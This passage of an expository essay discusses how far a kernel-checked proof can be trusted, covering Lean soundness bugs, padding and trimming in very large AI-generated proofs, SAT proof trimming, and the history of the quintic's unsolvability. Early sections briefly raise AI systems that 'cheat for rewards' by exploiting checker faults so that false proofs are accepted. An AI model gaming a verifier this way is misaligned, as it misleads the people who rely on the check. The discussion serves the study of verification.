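Now add a second checker that accepts every correct proof. Let m be the probability that it accepts a false proof that got past the first checker. The odds become

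prior odds × (0.5 ÷ 0.001) × (1 ÷ m).

If the second checker would miss the same fault one time in ten, about 1 of the 10 false proofs gets through, and the odds rise to about 50 to 1. If it would miss the fault half the time, about 5 get through, and the odds are about 10 to 1. If the two checkers' mistakes were unrelated, the second might miss the fault as rarely as one time in a thousand, and the odds would be about 5,000 to 1. A second copy of the same program would miss every fault the first one missed, so it adds nothing. Much therefore depends on how independently people wrote the two programs, which nobody can measure precisely.

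The figure of 0.001 depends on how hard the system searches for faults in the checker. If it searched hard enough to get proofs of 5% of false claims accepted, acceptance by one checker would multiply the odds that a claim is true by only 10. Even odds would become 10 to 1 in favor, and a claim with a prior chance of 1 in 100 would still probably be false, at odds of about 10 to 1 against.

The prior also affects how much suspicion a result deserves. Mathematicians were already almost certain that Fermat's Last Theorem was true, so a fault in the checker was never a likely reason for it to accept the proof. Kumar's disproof contradicted a conjecture that had survived extensive testing, and for a result like that, a bug in the checker deserves serious consideration even before anyone looks at the code.

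### Two readings of the record

In Xena, Buzzard says the truth lies somewhere between two common reactions to a proof that comes with Lean code. Some people conclude that the theorem is definitely correct. Others reply that the check is worth little, because Lean had a soundness bug and may well have more, and because AI systems cheat for rewards.

The sceptics can point to the eight soundness bugs that the developers fixed in a month, once people with strong AI models began looking. That rate gives little reason to think none are left. One of the eight was also in nanoda, the checker most people would have used for a second opinion. The quick repairs are less reassuring than they sound, because a fault can be exploited long before anyone reports it. The Rocq fault from March, for example, had been there since version 8.20, three major releases earlier.

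None of these faults overturned an established theorem. Ordinary proofs didn't depend on them, and people could recheck old proofs with the corrected kernel. The developers published an account of the Collatz fault within days and added tests and safeguards against similar mistakes.

The record supports confidence in proofs written by people and in AI proofs of results for which there was already good evidence. It supports much less confidence in a surprising new result from a heavily optimized system if only the official kernel has checked the proof. Such a proof should also pass current versions of several checkers, including one that has itself been proved correct. Anyone relying on a check from before 21 August should repeat it.

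Max has bet $256 that within a year someone will publish an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator but is wrong, and that experienced Lean programmers discussing it will take at least 48 hours to find the flaw. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean tools for the Mathlib Initiative, has bet against this. Both expect AI systems to find more soundness bugs, but they disagree about how long a false proof could go unnoticed.

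The length of a proof does matter here. Thomas thinks people would easily find a trick in a short file, but worries that they would miss the same trick in 100 million lines. He hopes nobody would have to find it by reading. Lean programmers can load the exported proof terms and test every definition automatically. One simple test is to write each definition back out as ordinary Lean code and see whether Lean still accepts it. The definition behind the Collatz disproof fails that test.

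## Padding, repetition and unused material

A type checker tests whether each step of a proof is valid but not whether it is relevant, so a proof with a thousand pointless lemmas passes as long as every lemma has a valid proof. Padding is material that a proof's conclusion does not need. This short Lean file contains four kinds.

```
set_option maxHeartbeats 400000

theorem never_used (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := rfl

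theorem comm_one (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b

theorem comm_two (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b

theorem main_result (a b c : Nat) : a + b + c = c + (b + a) := by
  have both : a + b = b + a ∧ 2 + 2 = 4 := ⟨comm_one a b, rfl⟩
  rw [both.left]
  exact comm_two (b + a) c
```

Nothing in the file uses the lemma `never_used`. The lemmas `comm_one` and `comm_two` prove the same statement, which is already in Lean's library as `Nat.add_comm`. The step named `both` proves "A and B", where A is a + b = b + a and B is 2 + 2 = 4, but the rest of the proof uses only A. The opening line is boilerplate, which a program puts at the top of every file whether or not the file needs it. It raises the limit on how much computing Lean may do, although this file stays far below the usual limit.

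Lean accepts the whole file. Two uses of `Nat.add_comm` would have been enough to prove the theorem.

### Why padding can't make a false theorem pass

A theorem reaches a lemma if its proof term refers to the lemma, either directly or through a chain of other references. A theorem depends only on what it reaches. The kernel records a lemma only after checking the lemma's proof, so a correct kernel has checked everything the theorem depends on, down to the axioms.

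If someone adds lemmas that the theorem doesn't use, directly or indirectly, the proof terms it depends on don't change, so the additions can't help a false theorem pass. Even if an added lemma is false and has `sorry` for a proof, Lean's list of axioms for the main theorem correctly omits `sorryAx`, because the theorem doesn't rely on that lemma.

The theorem may well depend on repeated lemmas and detours, unlike unused material. But they consist of valid steps, which lead from true statements only to true statements. A proof that establishes 2 + 2 = 4 along the way wastes a little time but is still valid.

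In a manuscript dated the day of the Riemann release, J. L. Nielsen argued that the proof was void because one condition, `anyGeometry`, was defined so that it always holds. Nielsen concluded that Lean had certified only the tautology that the Riemann hypothesis equals itself. To test the claim, Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, built all 175,187 files, which took 52 hours on a 20-core machine, and then followed every name from the main theorem. The theorem reaches 1,478,219 definitions, lemmas and other items, including `anyGeometry`, which is nine names along the shortest chain. The proof that the condition holds is created in one place, then wrapped and passed along, and Schiller found no step that extracts any information from it.

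Nielsen had therefore described the code correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion. A condition that always holds is harmless, because "if True, then P" is equivalent to P. A condition that never holds, like the one in the earlier theorem about a prime equal to 4, is dangerous only when it is a hypothesis of the final statement, and the Riemann theorem has no hypotheses.

Nielsen also objected that some quantities in the proof had been defined to fit the inequalities around them. Schiller answers with a short proof that 2xy ≤ x² + y², which defines H as (x² + y²)/2. Then xy ≤ H because (x − y)² is never negative, and H ≤ (x² + y²)/2 by definition, so the result follows. The proof is valid even though H was chosen to fit and the second inequality is trivial.

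Schiller doesn't claim that the proof would work without the geometric condition. Another part of the proof may need something in that position even if it never uses the condition itself, and testing this would require changing the definition and rebuilding everything that depends on it.

### What padding can hide

The argument holds only if the statement means what it seems to mean and the checker is correct. Padding can make both harder to confirm.

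An added line can change the statement itself, as in this file.

```
local infixl:65 (priority := high) " + " => Nat.mul

theorem surprising : 2 + 3 = 6 := rfl
```

The first line makes the plus sign stand for multiplication. The theorem therefore means that 2 times 3 is 6, which is true, and Lean accepts it. A reader would easily notice the first line in a two-line file but could miss it in one of 60,000 files. Comparator would catch it, because the statement would not match the challenge file.

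Padding among the definitions is harder to deal with. As with the classification of finite simple groups, someone has to pick out the definitions that affect the statement's meaning before reading them. Extra definitions also make it easier to overlook one that exploits a fault in the checker.

A more ordinary problem with repeated names is that they can lead people to undo each other's fixes. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, studied the volunteers who began tidying the Riemann proof within days of its release. The team examined 204 cases in which someone fixed a file that had already been fixed. In 81 of them, the later fix removed a line that the earlier one had added or restored a line that it had removed. Most of the reversals that the team inspected were over which of two declarations with the same name a line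 should refer to.

### The Fermat proof

About two weeks after finishing its Fermat proof, Claude wrote an assessment of it, which Anthropic published. About two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files also appear word for word in another proof file. Copied declarations make up about a fifth of the lines in these files, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files.

Much of this repetition comes from how the agents worked. They proved each of the 29,511 theorems in isolation and wrote about 533,000 helper lemmas that stayed local to the proof files. The platform let agents find and reuse one another's main theorems, but an agent that needed a small fact usually had to prove it itself, even if another agent already had. If two in five of the helper lemmas are repeats, the proof files contain more than 200,000 repeated lemmas.

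Boilerplate takes up even more space, with generated preambles making up 31% of the bytes. These preambles switch off parts of Lean's automation to keep each proof's environment the same when the library changes. Even so, 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files had to be changed when the team moved the project from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 and the matching version of Mathlib.

Entirely unused theorems were rare by comparison. The agents proved about 30,300 theorems on the platform, so the final proof left out about 800, or fewer than 3%.

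According to Anthropic, about 7% of the non-boilerplate lines in the final proof, or around 700,000 lines, came from earlier failed attempts. These lines aren't necessarily padding, because a failed attempt can still produce correct lemmas that a later proof needs.

Boilerplate accounts for about 2.5 million of the Fermat proof's 13 million lines, and copies for perhaps another 2.6 million. Removing both would leave roughly 8 million lines, more than three times the length of Mathlib.

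Libraries that people write and review have far less repetition. *Hashing Theorems Modulo Rewrites and Binder Permutation Enables Equivalence Search* (2026) reports a search of 286,264 theorem statements in Mathlib and two of Lean's basic libraries. The search found 1,747 redundant proofs (about 0.6% of the total), and the paper classes half of them as probably deliberate. The search also matched statements that differed only in small ways, such as the order of their variables, so a search for word-for-word repeats would have found fewer.

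*Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) compared four AI-generated libraries with Mathlib and two other libraries that people review, and some of the differences help explain the repetition. The AI systems marked 14% to 37% of their declarations as private, so no other file can use them, compared with 1% to 4% in the human-written libraries. The AI systems also proved more facts inside longer proofs, with 0.81 to 3.22 per theorem compared with 0.21 to 0.64. A fact that is private to one file or one proof has to be proved again wherever else someone needs it.

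Authorship may not be the whole explanation. Mathlib's community keeps a separate archive of one-off proofs, which have 0.89 inner steps per theorem, about as many as the AI libraries with fewer inner steps. A person or AI system that wants only a single theorem has less reason to make the lemmas reusable. But only 3.3% of the declarations in that archive are private, so the aim of proving a single theorem doesn't explain why AI systems make so many of theirs private.

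### Trimming a proof

Some padding can be removed mechanically. Suppose that a theorem comes with ten lemmas, and that their proofs use one another as follows.

| Item | What its proof uses |
|---|---|
| Theorem | L1, L2 |
| L1 | L3 |
| L2 | L4, and the first half of L5 |
| L3 | Axioms only |
| L4 (the same statement as L3) | Axioms only |
| L5 ("A and B") | L6, L7 |
| L6 ("A") | Axioms only |
| L7 ("B") | Axioms only |
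| L8 | L9 |
| L9 | L3 |
| L10 | Axioms only |

To trim the proof, we start from the theorem and mark L1 and L2, which it uses directly. Then we mark what those two use, which adds L3, L4 and L5. L5 adds L6 and L7, and after that there is nothing new to mark. L8, L9 and L10 are unmarked, so we delete them and check the proof again.

Three of the seven remaining lemmas are unnecessary. L4 repeats L3, and L5 and L7 can be avoided because L2 needs only A, which L6 proves on its own. Trimming can't remove these three because the current proof of the theorem uses them, directly or through other lemmas. Someone would have to rewrite the proof of L2 to use L3 and L6 directly. A second round of trimming would then leave only L1, L2, L3 and L6.

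A simpler rule is to delete anything that nothing else uses. The first pass removes L8 and L10 but keeps L9, because L8 uses it, so the rule has to be applied repeatedly. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes an AI-assisted formalization of statistical learning theory, uses this approach to remove unneeded steps inside proofs. These steps accumulate while an AI system explores, and removing one can leave others unused.

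### Trimming the Riemann proof

In *Pruned or Rewritten?* (2026), Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues calculated how much deleting unused declarations could shorten the Riemann proof. They used the version that volunteers had already tidied, which had 871,784 declarations. The five main theorems depend, directly or indirectly, on 826,654 of these, or 94.8%. Deleting the rest would remove only 2.8% of the lines that the declarations take up.

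Almost all the bulk was therefore in material that the theorems reach, but much of that material was still unnecessary. People at Anthropic, working with Claude, rewrote the proof. In the version that the Lean community adopted, the declarations take up about 1/37 as many lines as the reachable part of the volunteers' version. Only 47 of the adopted version's 26,018 declarations match one in the volunteers' version by name or statement text, and nine of those were fixed in advance because they state the theorems.

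Some of the excess consisted of wrappers, which do little more than restate or apply another result. After volunteers had collapsed 28,169 wrapper files, a rough automatic test still classified 11.6% of the remaining declarations as wrappers. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026), an expert review of a much smaller AI formalization, found similar declarations, including some that only renamed a standard library construction after the current application.

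Unused material is hard to identify reliably. The volunteers mostly assumed that they could delete a declaration if no other file used it. Takamatsu and colleagues found 454,574 such declarations, but 96.5% were used within their own files, and only 16,029 had no recorded use anywhere. About 45,000 declarations contribute nothing to the proofs of the main theorems, so some 29,000 of them must be used only by other unneeded declarations, like L9 in the example.

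On 25 November, a team member deleted eight declarations after a text search found no uses of them. The search had missed a name that appeared after a dot, as `V.thZero`, and the deletion stopped the project from compiling. Three minutes after the deletion went through, another change restored six of the eight.

Even a complete record of the proof terms may not show every lemma the source code needs, because Lean's simplifier, `simp`, can use a lemma without leaving the lemma's name in the proof term. When Takamatsu and colleagues tried deleting declarations with no recorded use from the rewritten proof, 111 of the 114 deletions that gave a result failed. Edited source therefore has to be checked again. Trimming the exported proof terms instead of the source avoids the problem, because the kernel never runs `simp`.

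### Proofs from SAT solvers

Trimming is well established for proofs from SAT solvers, programs that decide whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. The formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of several things to be true. If no choice of values works, the solver can output a proof that none does. The proof adds clauses until it reaches the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker* (Heule, 2016) describes the DRAT format, in which a step can also delete a clause, mainly to make checking faster.

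For example, take a formula with five clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or z
4. not x or not z
5. y or w

A solver might produce this proof that the formula can't be satisfied:

6. y or z (from 1 and 3)
7. x (from 1 and 2)
8. the empty clause (from 3, 4 and 7)

*Trimming Graphs Using Clausal Proof Optimization* (2019) describes the method that the checker DRAT-trim uses to work backwards through a proof. DRAT-trim first marks the empty clause. Checking that clause requires clauses 3, 4 and 7, so DRAT-trim marks those too. Checking clause 7 requires clauses 1 and 2, which it also marks. Clause 6 is unmarked, so DRAT-trim skips it, and the trimmed proof has two steps instead of three. Clause 5 of the formula is also unmarked, so the formula's other four clauses are contradictory on their own.

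DRAT-trim never checks clause 6. The rest of the proof doesn't depend on that clause, so the conclusion would hold even if the step were wrong.

This kind of trimming takes little extra work, because the program identifies what each step depends on while checking it. *DRAT-trim* (2014), the abstract of a seminar talk, states that checking takes about as much time and memory as solving. The tool's web page, *DRAT-trim*, gives a default time limit of 20,000 seconds (about five and a half hours) and lists options for saving the trimmed formula, the trimmed proof and a graph of which clauses depend on which.

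A trimmed proof isn't always the shortest one. A clause may follow from several different sets of earlier clauses, and the set DRAT-trim marks depends on the order in which it tries them. *Speculative SAT Modulo SAT* (2023) calls a step core if removing it makes the proof invalid, and gives a trimming method that leaves only core steps. Even then, a different proof of the same result might be much shorter.

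### When removing detours makes a proof longer

A simple rule removes the detour in the small Lean file. If a proof term combines a proof p of A and a proof q of B into a proof of "A and B", and then takes the first half, p can replace the whole expression:

```
And.left A B (And.intro A B p q)   becomes   p
```

Logicians also regard the use of a lemma as a detour, because it involves proving a general statement and then applying it to a particular case that could have been proved directly. They call this step a cut. Cut elimination replaces each use of a lemma with a copy of the lemma's proof, adapted to the case at hand. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved that every cut can be removed from a proof in standard first-order logic.

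Replacing each use of a lemma with the lemma's proof can make a proof far longer. Suppose a set of numbers contains 0, and contains n + 1 whenever it contains n. We want to prove, without induction, that it contains 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Lemma 1 uses the original rule twice to show that if the set contains n, it also contains n + 2. Lemma 2 uses Lemma 1 twice to get from n to n + 4. Each further lemma doubles the distance, so Lemma 20 gets from n to n + 1,048,576. These twenty lemmas take 40 steps in all, and applying the last one to 0 finishes the proof. With every lemma expanded, the proof uses the original rule 1,048,576 times.

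Without the lemmas, the proof has to use the original rule 1,048,576 times. With ten more lemmas, the short proof would have 60 steps and the version without lemmas would have over a billion. In the late 1970s, Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently found families of theorems for which the proof length without cuts (uses of lemmas) grows even faster, like a tower of exponentials, 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on.

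Removing a detour therefore shortens a proof when the proof takes the detour only once, as with "A and B" above. But a lemma that many proofs use saves space, and copying its proof into each of them would create the kind of repetition found in the Fermat files.

### What the counts measure

The Riemann proof had about 17.4 million lines when Alpöge released it, 14.6 million after the volunteers' work, and 479,000 after the rewriting. All three versions prove the same five theorems, although the first is about 36 times as long as the last. The rewritten proof is shorter than the volunteers' version because it has far fewer declarations. Their average length hardly changed, from 13.5 lines to 13.6.

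A line count gives a rough idea of how much computing a build will take. It is also an upper limit on how much Lean code the theorem needs, given the libraries the proof builds on. It doesn't show how much shorter a proof could be, and searching for the shortest one is infeasible for theorems like these.

Theorem counts depend heavily on whether they include helper lemmas. The Fermat proof has 29,511 theorems, or about 562,000 with the helper lemmas, many of which are copies. Claude's assessment compares the proof's length with Mathlib's but adds that the extra lines are "not 'more mathematics'".

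Counting distinct items is more informative, because repetition doesn't inflate the total. Takamatsu and colleagues found that the number of times a file used something from an outside library such as Mathlib fell by a factor of 35 between the volunteers' version of the Riemann proof and the rewritten one. The number of distinct items used fell only by about half, from 69,633 to 32,220. The two versions therefore differ much less in the range of existing mathematics they use than in length. The count of distinct items still includes whatever the detours use.

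## Ruffini's long proof, Abel's repair and Galois's short theory

A new idea can shorten a proof much more than deleting unneeded lemmas, which leaves the argument as it was. The usual example is the theorem that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. Paolo Ruffini's 500-page proof of 1799 became short without Évariste Galois's theory, and that theory became usable only after other people had written hundreds of pages about it. The familiar story, that nobody could follow Ruffini's proof and Galois replaced it about thirty years later with a few pages of new theory, is only partly right.

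### The theorem

The equation x² + bx + c = 0 has the solutions

x = (−b ± √(b² − 4c)) ÷ 2.

This formula uses only the coefficients b and c, arithmetic, and a square root. By the middle of the sixteenth century, Italian mathematicians had found formulas of the same kind for equations of degree three and four, which also use cube roots. For the next 250 years, people looked for a formula for the quintic, the equation of degree five.

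Ramond (2020) states in *Abel-Ruffini's Theorem* that the general polynomial equation of degree five or more has no solution that can be written in terms of its coefficients using only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and roots. Mathematicians call these roots radicals, and an equation is solvable by radicals if its solutions can be written this way. A quintic that is not solvable by radicals still has five solutions, and a computer can find them to a hundred decimal places about as easily as it can find a fifth root.

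### Ruffini's search for a reader

Ruffini taught mathematics and practised medicine in Modena. *Did you know?* (2015), a blog post by the publisher Collins, gives the length of his proof as over 500 pages, but that is closer to the length of his whole treatise. Cattelani Degani (2012) notes that the treatise also set out what people then knew about algebraic equations.

Ruffini had built on the work of Joseph-Louis Lagrange, the leading authority on the subject, and sent him a copy of his book in 1801. According to MacTutor's *Paolo Ruffini*, he got no reply. He sent a second copy and asked Lagrange to tell him sincerely if a proof was wrong or the book was useless. When that also went unanswered, he wrote again in 1802.

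Gianfrancesco Malfatti did respond, but his objection rested on a misunderstanding. Sørensen (2010), in *The Mathematics of Niels Henrik Abel*, adds that Malfatti had earlier published his own general solution, which Ruffini's theorem contradicted. Ruffini answered him in print and kept rewriting the proof, producing five versions by 1813. He asked the Institute in Paris for a verdict and learned only that Lagrange had found little in the work worth his attention. The Royal Society in London told him that it did not approve individual works but was quite sure that his work proved what he claimed.

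Ruffini's proof had a gap, but in September 1821, less than a year before Ruffini died, Augustin-Louis Cauchy wrote to him that the work completely proved the theorem. Cauchy was one of the best mathematicians in Europe and knew this area well, having generalized some of Ruffini's results.

Raymond Ayoub, in a 1980 study of Ruffini quoted by MacTutor, suggests that mathematicians weren't ready for the result, that permutations were too exotic a method, and that the early versions were hard to follow. Ruffini had to invent much of what we now call group theory. Niels Henrik Abel later wrote that Ruffini's work was so complicated that it was very difficult to judge whether the reasoning was valid, which is much the same complaint people now make about million-line proofs.

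### Permuting the roots

Ruffini studied what happens when the solutions, or roots, of an equation change places. Let r and s be the roots of x² + bx + c = 0. Then b = −(r + s) and c = rs, so swapping r and s changes neither coefficient. The quadratic formula contains the square root of b² − 4c, which equals (r − s)². That square root is either r − s or s − r, and the swap turns one into the other. The formula can give two different answers because the square root changes under the swap although the coefficients don't.

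A quintic has five roots, r₁ to r₅, which can be arranged in 120 orders. The coefficients are the same in every order. A formula would have to use arithmetic and radicals to get from the coefficients to r₁, which does change when the roots are reordered.

In 1799 Ruffini ruled this out mostly by working through cases. He classified the possible collections of permutations and showed that no expression in the five roots takes exactly 3, 4 or 8 different values as the roots change places. (The expression r₁ takes five values, and the product of all the roots takes one.) He then examined which radicals a formula could begin with. His friend Pietro Abbati replaced much of the case work with general arguments. The core of the 1813 version of the proof is short enough to give here, following Sørensen's account.

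Suppose a formula uses a radical y with yᵖ = P, and P stays the same when any three of the five roots rotate (for example, r₁ becomes r₂, r₂ becomes r₃ and r₃ becomes r₁) and when all five rotate.

1. Rotate all five roots. P doesn't change, so the new value of y is still a pth root of P. It must be βy for some number β. Five rotations bring every root back to its place, so β⁵ = 1.
2. Rotate only r₁, r₂ and r₃. By the same reasoning y becomes γy, with γ³ = 1.
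3. Do both, one after the other. The combined move is again a rotation of all five roots, though in a different order, and it turns y into βγy. Doing it five times gives (βγ)⁵ = 1, and since β⁵ = 1, also γ⁵ = 1.
4. Because γ³ = 1, γ⁶ = 1 as well. Dividing by γ⁵ = 1 leaves γ = 1.

So y stays the same when r₁, r₂ and r₃ rotate, and the argument works for any other three roots. Any rotation of five roots is a combination of rotations of three, so it leaves y the same too. Each new radical therefore has the property that P had. The coefficients also have it, and arithmetic preserves it, so everything the formula can produce has it. But r₁ becomes r₂ when the first three roots rotate, so no formula can produce r₁.

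With only three or four roots, we can't rotate five, so step 1 doesn't apply, and a cube root can change when three roots rotate. The formula for degree three depends on that change.

### The gap

The proof relies repeatedly on what happens to y when the roots change places. This makes sense only if y is an expression in the roots, as √(b² − 4c) is r − s. Ruffini assumed without proof that every radical in a supposed solution can be written in terms of the roots using arithmetic alone.

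Not every correct formula satisfies this assumption. Here is one for the quadratic that doesn't:

x = (−b ± √(b² − 4c)) ÷ 2 + √b − √b.

Since b = −(r + s), the extra radical is the square root of −(r + s), which cannot be formed from r and s by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In this example √b cancels, so the formula doesn't need it. But an unknown formula for the quintic might depend on a radical of this sort nested deep inside others. To rule out every formula, Ruffini needed to know that such radicals can always be avoided.

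The 1799 version had a separate fault. Sørensen, citing the historian Heinrich Burkhardt, notes that Ruffini's classification missed one of the groups of permutations.

### Abel's repair

In 1821, while still at school in Norway, Abel thought he had found the formula. Carl Ferdinand Degen, a professor in Copenhagen, asked him to test it on a specific equation, such as x⁵ − 2x⁴ + 3x² − 4x + 5 = 0, and Abel apparently found his mistake that way. Three years later he published a proof that no such formula exists. He paid for the printing himself and compressed the argument into six pages, which left several steps unclear. He published a fuller version in 1826 in the first issue of Crelle's, a new German journal.

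Sørensen concludes from the mathematics that Abel worked independently of Ruffini. But Abel used Cauchy's theorem about how many values an expression can take. Cauchy had understood Ruffini's work and generalized the theorem from it, so part of that work reached Abel through Cauchy.

In his 1826 paper, Abel proved the statement that Ruffini had assumed. If an equation can be solved by radicals, the solution can always be written so that every radical in it is a rational expression in the equation's roots and roots of 1.

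Suppose that q + √p is a root, where p and q may contain simpler radicals, and that arithmetic on those simpler quantities can't produce √p. Substitute q + √p into the equation and multiply out. Every even power of √p is free of the square root, so the result has the form

A + B√p = 0,

where √p appears in neither A nor B. If B were not 0, √p would equal −A/B, which we have just excluded. So B = 0, and then A = 0 too. It follows that A − B√p = 0, which means that q − √p is also a root. Subtracting one root from the other and halving gives √p. The radical is half the difference of two roots.

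For an nth root, the same method yields n roots of the equation, and a suitable combination of them isolates the radical. Abel then repeated the argument on the radicals inside p and q until he reached the innermost one.

With this lemma he could finish by counting how many values an expression takes when the roots change places. In one case he arrived at an equation with a fifth root on the left, which takes at most 5 values, and an expression on the right that takes 120.

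Abel's proof also needed some repair. William Rowan Hamilton in 1839 and Leo Königsberger in 1869 pointed out a wrong claim about how deeply certain radicals are nested, though nothing later in the proof depends on it. Another step uses a chain of equations that Sørensen can't see how to justify. Abel gave a clearer argument for that step in a letter to Külp, a mathematician who had asked about the proof. Mathematicians still came to regard the 1826 paper as rigorous, and they were right that it could be fixed.

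### Galois's group

Ruffini and Abel asked whether a single formula could solve all quintics. *A short elementary proof of the insolvability of the equation of degree* (2015) quotes the remark that Abel's methods did not rule out a special formula for each particular quintic. Some quintics do have one, such as x⁵ + 3 = 0, which has the solution −⁵√3. Galois found a test that determines whether any given equation has such a formula.

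Galois assigned to every equation a set of permutations of its roots, now called its Galois group. For example, the equation (x² − 2)(x² − 3) = 0 has the roots √2, −√2, √3 and −√3. Four roots have 24 permutations, but most of these make some true equation between the roots false. The square of √2 is 2, for instance, so √3 can't take its place. The Galois group consists of the four permutations that preserve every true equation with rational coefficients between the roots: leaving all the roots in place, swapping √2 with −√2, swapping √3 with −√3, and making both swaps.

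If √2 is also allowed in the coefficients, the statement "the first root equals √2" must stay true. This rules out the first swap and leaves two permutations. Allowing √3 rules out the other swap. Once the only permutation left is the one that moves nothing, every root can be written using the radicals allowed so far.

If the necessary roots of 1 are already available, a radical can shrink a group only to a normal subgroup with a cyclic quotient. Roughly, this means that the larger group behaves like the turns of a wheel if one ignores differences that lie within the smaller group. The lecture notes *Solutions to polynomial equations* define a group as solvable if a chain of such steps leads from the whole group down to the trivial one. Galois's theorem, as the notes *Galois Theory* (2024) state it for rational coefficients, is that an equation is solvable by radicals exactly when its group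 is solvable.

For an equation with no special relations between its roots, the group contains every permutation, and the chains look like this.

| Degree | Number of permutations at each stage | Matching radicals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 1 | A square root |
| 3 | 6, 3, 1 | A square root, then a cube root |
| 4 | 24, 12, 4, 2, 1 | A square root, a cube root, two more square roots |
| 5 | 120, 60, and no further | A square root, then nothing helps |

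We can see why the last chain stops by using the fact that two turns of a wheel give the same result in either order. This means that if we carry out a permutation a, then b, then undo a, then undo b, the result must lie in the next smaller group. If a rotates roots 1, 2 and 3, and b rotates roots 3, 4 and 5, the four moves leave 1 and 4 where they began and send 2 to 3, 3 to 5, and 5 to 2, which is another rotation of three roots.

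Every rotation of three roots arises in this way from two others that share only one root. So if one group in the chain contains all the rotations of three, the next group does too, and the chain never reaches the trivial group. With four roots, any two sets of three share at least two, so this obstacle doesn't arise.

*Galois Theory* gives x⁵ − 6x + 3 = 0 as an equation whose group contains all 120 permutations of its roots. Radicals can't express these roots, so no formula in radicals works for every quintic.

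### What made the theory short

Galois submitted his memoir to the Academy of Sciences in Paris in January 1831. That July, Siméon Denis Poisson, reporting for himself and Sylvestre Lacroix, found the reasoning neither clear nor developed enough to judge. Galois died after a duel in 1832, aged 20. Joseph Liouville printed the memoir in 1846.

Poisson's criticism was partly justified. Ehrhardt (2011), in *Évariste Galois and the Social Time of Mathematics*, describes the memoir as short and cryptic, with most of its proofs missing. Galois had written beside one proposition that the proof needed completing and that he had no time. Liouville worked out a proof of it for himself. Ehrhardt adds that the memoir doesn't contain what we now call Galois theory, which other mathematicians took about a century to build. One of them, Camille Jordan, presented his 1870 treatise as only a commentary on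 Galois, though it has 667 pages, more than Ruffini's was said to have.

Ruffini's last version of the proof was short. Ayoub asks of it, "Can anything be more elegant?" and considers it essentially the same as a proof that Pierre Wantzel published in 1845, crediting both Abel and Ruffini. Modern authors have also found short proofs that use little of Galois's theory. In *Galois Lite*, Stewart (2010) proves that x⁵ − 80x + 30 = 0 is unsolvable by radicals, using mostly facts known in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and not the concept of a solvable group.

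The quintic therefore didn't need Galois's concept to have a short proof, but the concept made short answers possible for a much larger set of questions. An equation's Galois group determines whether it is solvable, whatever its degree, whereas Ruffini's study of five roots doesn't determine whether a particular quintic such as x⁵ − 6x + 3 = 0 is. Developing the theory takes hundreds of pages, but later proofs can cite it. Similarly, the Grothendieck counterexample took only 1,076 lines because Mathlib already contained the algebra it needed.

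### What a checker would have changed

Ruffini spent more than a decade asking whether his proof was right. A proof assistant would have quickly rejected the first step that permutes the roots inside a radical, because Ruffini had not proved that the radical was an expression in the roots. He could then have proved the missing lemma or added it to the theorem as a hypothesis that every reader would see. The proof assistant would also have found the missing case in the 1799 classification. Once he had a complete formal proof, Malfatti's objection would have given no reason to doubt it.

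He could not have learned from the rejection whether the missing lemma was true, because a checker responds the same way to a gap that someone can fill in two pages and to one that invalidates the whole argument. The rejection would not have led anyone to Galois's group either. With the lemma and the missing case supplied, the kernel would accept Ruffini's long list of cases as readily as a proof through Galois theory.

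People have since proved the theorem formally, using Galois's ideas. Bernard, Cohen and colleagues (2021) did so in Rocq (then called Coq) in *Unsolvability of the Quintic Formalized in Dependent Type Theory*. Their announcement, *A formal proof of Abel-Ruffini Theorem in Coq*, includes the final formal statement, which says that radicals can't solve a single equation, x⁵ − 4x + 2 = 0. The proof assumes no extra axioms and includes Galois's theorem linking solvable equations to solvable groups. A Lean proof followed a few months later, as *Formalizing Galois Theory* (2021) reports. The Lean community's *Construction of an algebraic number that is not solvable by radicals* documents the Lean file, which also works with a specific quintic.

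These statements concern one equation, whereas the theorem Ruffini and Abel had in mind concerns a formula in unspecified coefficients. *A short elementary proof of the insolvability of the equation of degree* remarks that neither man had a statement of the theorem that would count as precise today. Anyone formalizing it has to choose among several reasonable statements.

Kim Morrison chose another statement of the theorem for a public set of test problems. The Lean problem, *Abel–Ruffini theorem*, requires a proof that, for each n of at least 1, every root of every rational polynomial of degree n can be expressed in radicals if and only if n is at most 4. The proof must therefore include the solvability of degrees one to four, which Mathlib lacked in this form. Four AI systems proved the statement between 2 and 6 June 2026. Lean checks entries on the problem set's leaderboard with comparator.

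### Does every long proof have a short one?

We know from logic that a proof of forty million lines is not always a sign that someone has yet to find the right concept.

In a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, no computable rule can set a length limit for each statement such that every theorem has a proof within its limit. If such a rule existed, a program could decide whether any statement has a proof by checking every text up to the limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this.

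In the same year Kurt Gödel published a short note comparing arithmetic that deals only with numbers to stronger systems that also deal with sets of numbers, then sets of those sets, and so on. He stated that for any computable function f, some theorems have a proof of L steps in the stronger system, while every proof in the weaker one takes more than f(L) steps. The function could, for example, turn 10 into 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 10. He gave no proof in the note, but Samuel Buss published one in 1994.

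A sentence that refers to itself shows how such a gap can arise. Let N be 10 to the power of 100, and consider:

"This sentence has no proof in basic arithmetic with fewer than N symbols."

If the sentence had a proof in basic arithmetic with fewer than N symbols, basic arithmetic could verify that the proof exists, and so refute the sentence as well as prove it. If basic arithmetic is consistent, this can't happen, so the sentence is true. This argument takes a few lines, and it can be written as a short formal proof in a stronger system that can prove basic arithmetic consistent. Basic arithmetic can also prove the sentence, by checking every text with fewer than N symbols and confirming that none is a proof of it. But every proof of the sentence in basic arithmetic has at least N symbols, because the sentence is true.

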